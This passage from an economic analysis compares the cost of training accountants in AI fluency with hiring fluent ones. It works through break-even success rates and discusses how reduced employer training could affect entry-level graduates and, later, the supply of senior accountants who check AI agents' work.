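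The trained accountant may also ask for the premium, since her new skill is useful to other employers. Training remains cheaper as long as her raise is less than about two-thirds of the premium. The Danish payroll records suggest that employers have not had to pay much, but the records stop at the end of 2024.

The calculation also assumes that training works. If it fails, the company goes without the extra 5% of output for three years, which costs $10,500 instead of the $880 for catching up. Training is still cheaper for a vacancy if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time.

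Training has to succeed more often when the gap in output is larger. In the earlier example of two administrators, the gap was 17.5% with agents that can help with half of the working week. At that gap, failed training would cost $36,750 in lost output, and training would have to succeed about 86% of the time. If competition for fluent people doubled the premium to 10%, the required success rate would fall to about 55%.

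The answer therefore depends mainly on how much more a fluent accountant produces than one who isn't fluent, and on what share of trainees become fluent. Trials have not measured that share. In Public First's pilot, 71% of participants were using AI several times a week after three months. That rate would be more than enough for the small gap but too low for the large one at a 5% premium. Not all frequent users are fluent, though, so the true success rate is probably lower. The hiring side of the comparison is uncertain too, because it assumes that the company can recognise a fluent applicant, and nobody has shown that the available tests can do that.

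### Entry-level applicants if firms stop training

Employers may also cut training because they expect AI to do the work that trainees used to do. *Automation in the Wake of GenAI* (Gschwendt and Schilter, 2026) tested this in an experiment with firms. It separated cuts that reflect lower demand for the occupation from cuts by firms that still need trained specialists but train fewer of them. The second kind accounted for less than a third of the average reduction in training, but its share was substantially larger where AI automates many of the tasks and in routine, AI-exposed occupations, a description that fits much of bookkeeping.

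A strict fluency requirement would add to the problem. Suppose 100 accounting graduates compete for 60 entry-level jobs each year, and 30 of them are already fluent with AI. If every employer requires fluency and none provides training, those 30 get jobs and the other 30 jobs stay empty, or employers bid up the pay of the same 30 people. Seventy graduates find no accounting job, including some who are better at accounting than those hired. If employers instead hire for accounting ability and train recruits who lack AI skills, they can fill all 60 jobs.

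Each employer still has a reason to leave the training to others, because a trained recruit can leave for a competitor. If most employers do this, applicants' fluency will depend on whether they had access to the tools at university, could afford a subscription or previously worked somewhere that encouraged AI use. Graduates who are not hired as a result will also miss the years of ordinary accounting practice that would have taught them which entries to doubt, so firms will later have fewer senior accountants who can check what the agents produce.
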